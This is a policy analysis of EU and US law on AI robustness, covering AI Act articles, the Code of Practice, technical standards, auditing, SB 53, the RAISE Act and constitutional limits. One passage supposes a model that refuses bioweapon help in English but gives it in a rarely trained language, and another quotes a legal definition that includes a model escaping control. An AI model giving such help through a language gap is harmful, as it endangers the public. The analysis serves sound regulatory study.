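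For most of the listed purposes, the provider must also upload the instructions to a public EU database. This duty does not cover medical devices, so an outside researcher could compare recruitment tools more easily than X-ray tools.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and additional ones if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* contains the wording on evaluation for these larger models.

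| Provision | Models covered | Operative words | Does it require shift results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | All, with an open-source exemption | Documentation including "the results of its evaluation", for authorities on request | Only if the provider ran such a test |
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | All, with an open-source exemption | "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations", for companies building on the model | No, Annex XII lists no test results |
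| Article 55(1)(a) | Systemic risk | Evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Only where a shift affects a systemic risk |
| Annex XI, Section 2 | Systemic risk | "evaluation results" and a method for identifying limitations | Not by name |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Systemic risk | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | No |

Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act does not require general-purpose models to withstand distribution shifts or noisy data. They suggest that political negotiations may explain the gap, because the Act's first draft did not cover such models. Another explanation is practical, since Article 15 ties the appropriate level of robustness to a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

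Article 55(1)(a) may still cover some shifts. Suppose a model refuses to help with a biological weapon when someone asks in English but helps when they ask in a language that was rare in its safety training. The change of language is a distribution shift and the resulting risk is systemic, so a competent evaluation should test for it. A pharmacy chatbot that mishandles misspelled medicine names would not pose the same kind of risk, because each error harms one customer at a time.

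#### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk should run evaluations that have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has external validity if its results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Distribution shift between the test and actual use can undermine external validity, so this criterion is the Code's most useful idea for a robustness mandate.

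However, the commitment applies to evaluations of systemic risks. Under the Code, signatories must always consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They publish summaries only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. A hospital would therefore learn little about how a model performs on its patients.

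The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Providers may rely on an approved code to show compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

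#### The stricter rule that Parliament wanted

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position with a separate Article 28b for foundation models. Every provider would have had to comply before putting a model on the market, even under an open-source licence. The model would have needed appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle, and providers would have had to assess them through extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts.

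Providers would also have registered each model in an EU database, with a description of its benchmark performance and the results of internal and external tests. This would have made selective reporting easier to spot, because researchers could have looked up all the models in one place.

France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed codes of conduct and compulsory model cards instead, initially without sanctions. The final Act kept the documentation requirement for all models, with exemptions for open-source ones, but required evaluation only for models with systemic risk. Europe therefore gave up a general duty to test models before release, although even Article 28b did not mention distribution shift or set a common test. Under that article, a provider could have met the duty to describe its results by registering excellent scores on data similar to the model's training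 data.

#### Companies that build on a model

The Act requires model providers to give information to companies further down the chain. The European Commission's *Recital 101* attributes to providers "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain", because these companies need to understand a model before they build on it. The Commission gives the same reason for the documentation duty, and adds that the companies have their own obligations under the Act.

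A company that turns a general-purpose model into pneumonia software must ensure that the finished product satisfies Article 15. Annex XII entitles the company to know, for example, which kinds of input the model accepts and, where applicable, where the training data came from. This information helps the company guess which patients or scanners the model may handle poorly, but Annex XII doesn't entitle it to the provider's test results.

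Article 25(4) goes further by requiring the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. This should strengthen a small company's position in negotiations. But a model's provider can hardly share results from a test it never ran, and the maker of a pharmacy chatbot that isn't high-risk has no right to such an agreement.

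Further training creates another gap, because it can make the original provider's robustness results obsolete. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify or fine-tune a model do not automatically take on all the obligations of a model provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for becoming a provider of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning would not approach. This is sensible for paperwork, since few small firms could document a model they didn't build, but it also means that nobody below the threshold has to re-evaluate the adapted model itself. The rules for high-risk systems would require a new test only if the product is high-risk.

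### Standards that leave the test open

The Act relies on technical standards to turn its general requirements into tests. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a standard accepted by the Commission is presumed to comply. A good standard on distribution shift could therefore give "as resilient as possible" a definite meaning.

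Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that such a standard has to settle two things. One is "robustness of what", meaning which aspect of performance must remain stable. This varies between systems, so they need different measures. A filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it also rejects many suitable ones, while a shop may accept false alarms from a detection system that catches most thieves.

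"Robustness to what" refers to the changes a system must withstand. One international document that Tamponi and colleagues discuss describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No test could establish that, so someone has to choose the circumstances. Tamponi and colleagues say the right choice depends on the use, the data and the type of model. A standard for all AI systems has to leave both the measure and the list of changes open, because those that suited the video filter would be useless for an X-ray detector.

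They illustrate this with two research projects that used similar neural networks to detect disease in images.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Tissue slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas | Chest X-rays from Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | Slides from Aachen, Germany | X-rays from Shenzhen and from an American collection |
| Robustness test | Six kinds of deliberate attack | Change of population |
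| Measure | AUROC before and after, and the attacks' success rate | AUROC before and after |

Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context can call for very different tests. The comparison between the kidney-cancer and tuberculosis projects is weaker evidence for this than it seems, since the projects may differ mainly because their researchers were studying different problems. Laboratories stain and scan slides differently, so a kidney-cancer product needs testing at new hospitals at least as much as a tuberculosis product does. If a standard lets context determine the test and the provider describes the context, the provider could leave out the shift that its product handles badly.

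#### General or specific standards

EU institutions have given the standards bodies mixed instructions. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of general standards, with additions for particular sectors only when strictly necessary. The Commission has formally asked CEN and CENELEC for specifications for particular uses where relevant, or at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them.

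General standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, and a small company can follow one document instead of several. But a standard that requires a provider to "select relevant perturbations" still leaves the provider to decide which perturbations are relevant, as the Act does.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered compromise. General standards would define terms and principles, and separate standards for each field would list the changes that matter there. A public repository would hold recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could suggest new ones. The lists for each field would resemble the robustness specifications that Xian and colleagues want for biomedical models.

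The repository would address a weakness of written standards, because a benchmark can become useless within months, as happened with the software tests that OpenAI recommended and then withdrew. But companies could also use it to promote tests on which their own products do well. The standards bodies would maintain the repository, and providers' suggestions would remain informal until an official update. This arrangement limits that risk but slows the updates.

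In late 2025, European standards bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness, an overview of methods for neural networks. A planned part of the same series was to cover distribution shift, but only for neural networks and with little distinction between their types or uses. These documents left general-purpose models largely uncovered.

The standards were due in April 2025, but by the end of that year the bodies writing them expected to finish in early 2026. In July 2026, the European Union cited the standards' continued delay as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties.

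#### What an audit should examine

A standard is also useless without someone who can judge the evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing from auditing. A test might measure accuracy on blurred images, and an auditor then decides whether that result and the other evidence support a stated claim that a particular system meets a fixed criterion under particular conditions.

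To find out what such audits need, the researchers screened 2,890 publications and derived 43 requirements from the 74 they kept. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the researchers' threshold for strong support.

This measures what practitioners support. It doesn't show that audits following the list find more failures, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. Because almost every item gets strong support, the list also gives little help to an auditor who has a week to examine a product and must decide what to skip. The search terms favoured studies with interviews or surveys of practitioners, so the review may have missed some technical research on how tests fail.

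Practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers, which is particularly relevant to foundation models. An auditor of pneumonia software may be able to send X-rays to the underlying model and record its answers, but have no access to its training data. Owotogbe and colleagues call this black-box access. It lets the auditor measure a drop in performance at a new hospital, but often not explain the drop or check for contamination.

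### What applies, and from when

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, demand changes and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

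The power to evaluate a model is potentially important because it would let the Commission run a test that the provider had avoided. But the Commission may evaluate a model only to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Ordinary losses of accuracy in a new population would rarely be grounds for an evaluation.

The European Union has postponed the high-risk rules, which do cover robustness, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. According to the amending law, delays in standards and in setting up national authorities would have raised costs too much to justify the original date. Providers had a fair complaint, since they would have had to prove compliance with a requirement that nobody had translated into tests. But the postponement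 also means that products will reach patients and job applicants for longer without being subject to the Act's robustness duties.

Another change could have a longer effect. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant start date, it may keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rule suits AI poorly, though it is reasonable for a product such as a lift, which works much the same in each building. Pneumonia software that went on sale in July 2028 could be sold unchanged to a hundred new hospitals in 2030 without meeting the requirements, even though each new hospital is a possible distribution shift. Medical device law would still apply.

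The Commission must also adopt rules by August 2027 on when existing product laws can replace parts of the AI Act, including Article 15. It may allow this only if the other law gives equal or better protection. For medical devices, meeting that condition could depend on whether general safety rules count as equivalent to an explicit duty of robustness.

### State laws and federal tests in the United States

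California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Before or when it releases such a model, a developer must publish a report that includes the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of "catastrophic risk", including their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

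The law defines that risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A hundred deaths from a model misreading X-rays in a thousand hospitals would not count, because they would result from many separate errors and because misdiagnosis isn't on the list.

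A robustness law could build on SB 53, which already requires developers to name a model's supported languages and intended uses at release. Testers need this information to choose which distribution shifts to test. At present, a developer may list Vietnamese without publishing evidence of how well the model works in it. California could require a score for each language without creating a new kind of report.

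New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and like that law it focuses on catastrophic risk. It adds an oversight office and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Neither state requires developers to report results under distribution shift, so these laws would not have revealed the pneumonia model's 61% accuracy for patients over 70.

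Lawmakers have good reasons to focus on catastrophes. Catastrophes may be irreversible, lawmakers can define them without choosing among thousands of uses, and hospitals or employers are better placed to notice ordinary errors. But these customers can miss ordinary errors too, especially when each sees only a few cases.

Federal testing is narrower still. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a framework in August 2026 for assessing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The framework followed an executive order of June 2, and developers may decline to take part. Such an assessment would not measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar patients. HTI-1, the only federal rule with explicit fields for external validation, covered predictive tools in health records, but the government has repealed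 its disclosure duties.

### Constitutional and federal limits

A developer could challenge an American reporting mandate as compelled speech under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force companies to speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), however, the Supreme Court allowed governments to require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services, provided that the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts review many other compelled statements much more strictly, and the government often loses. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to California's requirement that pregnancy clinics provide notices about state services, including abortion.

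Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show how the First Amendment could affect AI laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court reached the same conclusion about a duty to assess and report whether services might expose children to harmful material, even though the reports went to the state and not to the public. Robustness reports might therefore face a challenge even if companies sent them only to a regulator.

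Requiring developers to report a robustness score looks safer than either of those duties. Like a car's fuel consumption, a model's accuracy of 92% for patients at one hospital and 78% at another is a fact about a product. A developer might reply that choosing the groups and measures involves judgement, and that a low score on an unrepresentative test would mislead its customers. A legislature could weaken that objection by specifying the test and letting the developer add its own explanation. Requiring the developer to state whether the model was "fair" or "safe" for older patients would be riskier. None of these cases involved test results for an AI model, so the outcome is uncertain.

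A requirement to run a test regulates conduct more than speech, so it should be easier to defend than a requirement to publish an opinion. But if a state required only testing, developers would not have to show buyers the results.

#### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, and the federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state standards.

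An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. That requires an act of Congress, a court ruling, or a rule from an agency that Congress has given the necessary power. Developers therefore have to obey SB 53 unless one of these overrides it, but a state considering a new robustness mandate has to expect a lawsuit.

Supporters of a single federal rule have a good argument on robustness. If California tested a model on one set of dialects and New York on another, developers would pay for two tests and buyers still couldn't compare the results with those from a third state. A national test would be cheaper and more informative. But pre-emption can remove state rules without putting a national test in their place, and a voluntary assessment of hacking ability would not substitute for one. State laws can also show which disclosures are useful before Congress chooses one.

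### Open weights and too few testers

European law requires the least of developers who publish their models' weights, even though these developers can't recall a faulty model. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) marks the duties to document a model for authorities and for companies building on it as "Except free open-source". A developer qualifies for this exemption if it publishes the weights and certain technical information under a free licence and the model poses no systemic risk.

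There are sound reasons for the exemption. Outsiders can test a published model without asking permission, and many of the developers are universities or small firms for which paperwork is a burden. Free access also lets a hospital adapt the model to its own patients. These reasons justify lighter documentation better than they justify withholding the results of tests the developer has already run. Publishing those results would take a few hours, and companies that download the model have no contract through which to request them.

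In the United States, a ban on releasing untested weights could raise a further constitutional question, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The analogy between code and weights may fail, since weights are numbers that training produces and few people could read any meaning in them. If it holds, a developer could argue that the ban restrains publication in advance, which courts rarely allow. A duty to publish test results alongside the weights would be easier to defend than a ban.

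Authorities need people who can check what developers submit. In July 2026, the European Union wrote that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the AI Office, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. This suggests that legislators did not consider the staffing secure. The statement is in the introductory part of the law, which explains the law's aims but isn't binding.

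The shortage extends to the bodies that assess products. The same law lets organisations already approved under other product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months from July 27, 2026, under certain conditions, before they obtain separate approval under the AI Act. This should prevent a backlog of products awaiting assessment. But an organisation that can inspect an X-ray machine may not know whether 200 patients from one hospital are enough to test the software that reads the images.

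Private laboratories could do some of the testing, but those that depend on developers for income have an incentive to favor them. Public testers avoid that conflict but have to compete with developers for staff. Meanwhile, the AI Office has more to oversee, because the amended Act makes it responsible for both general-purpose models and many products built on them within the same corporate group.
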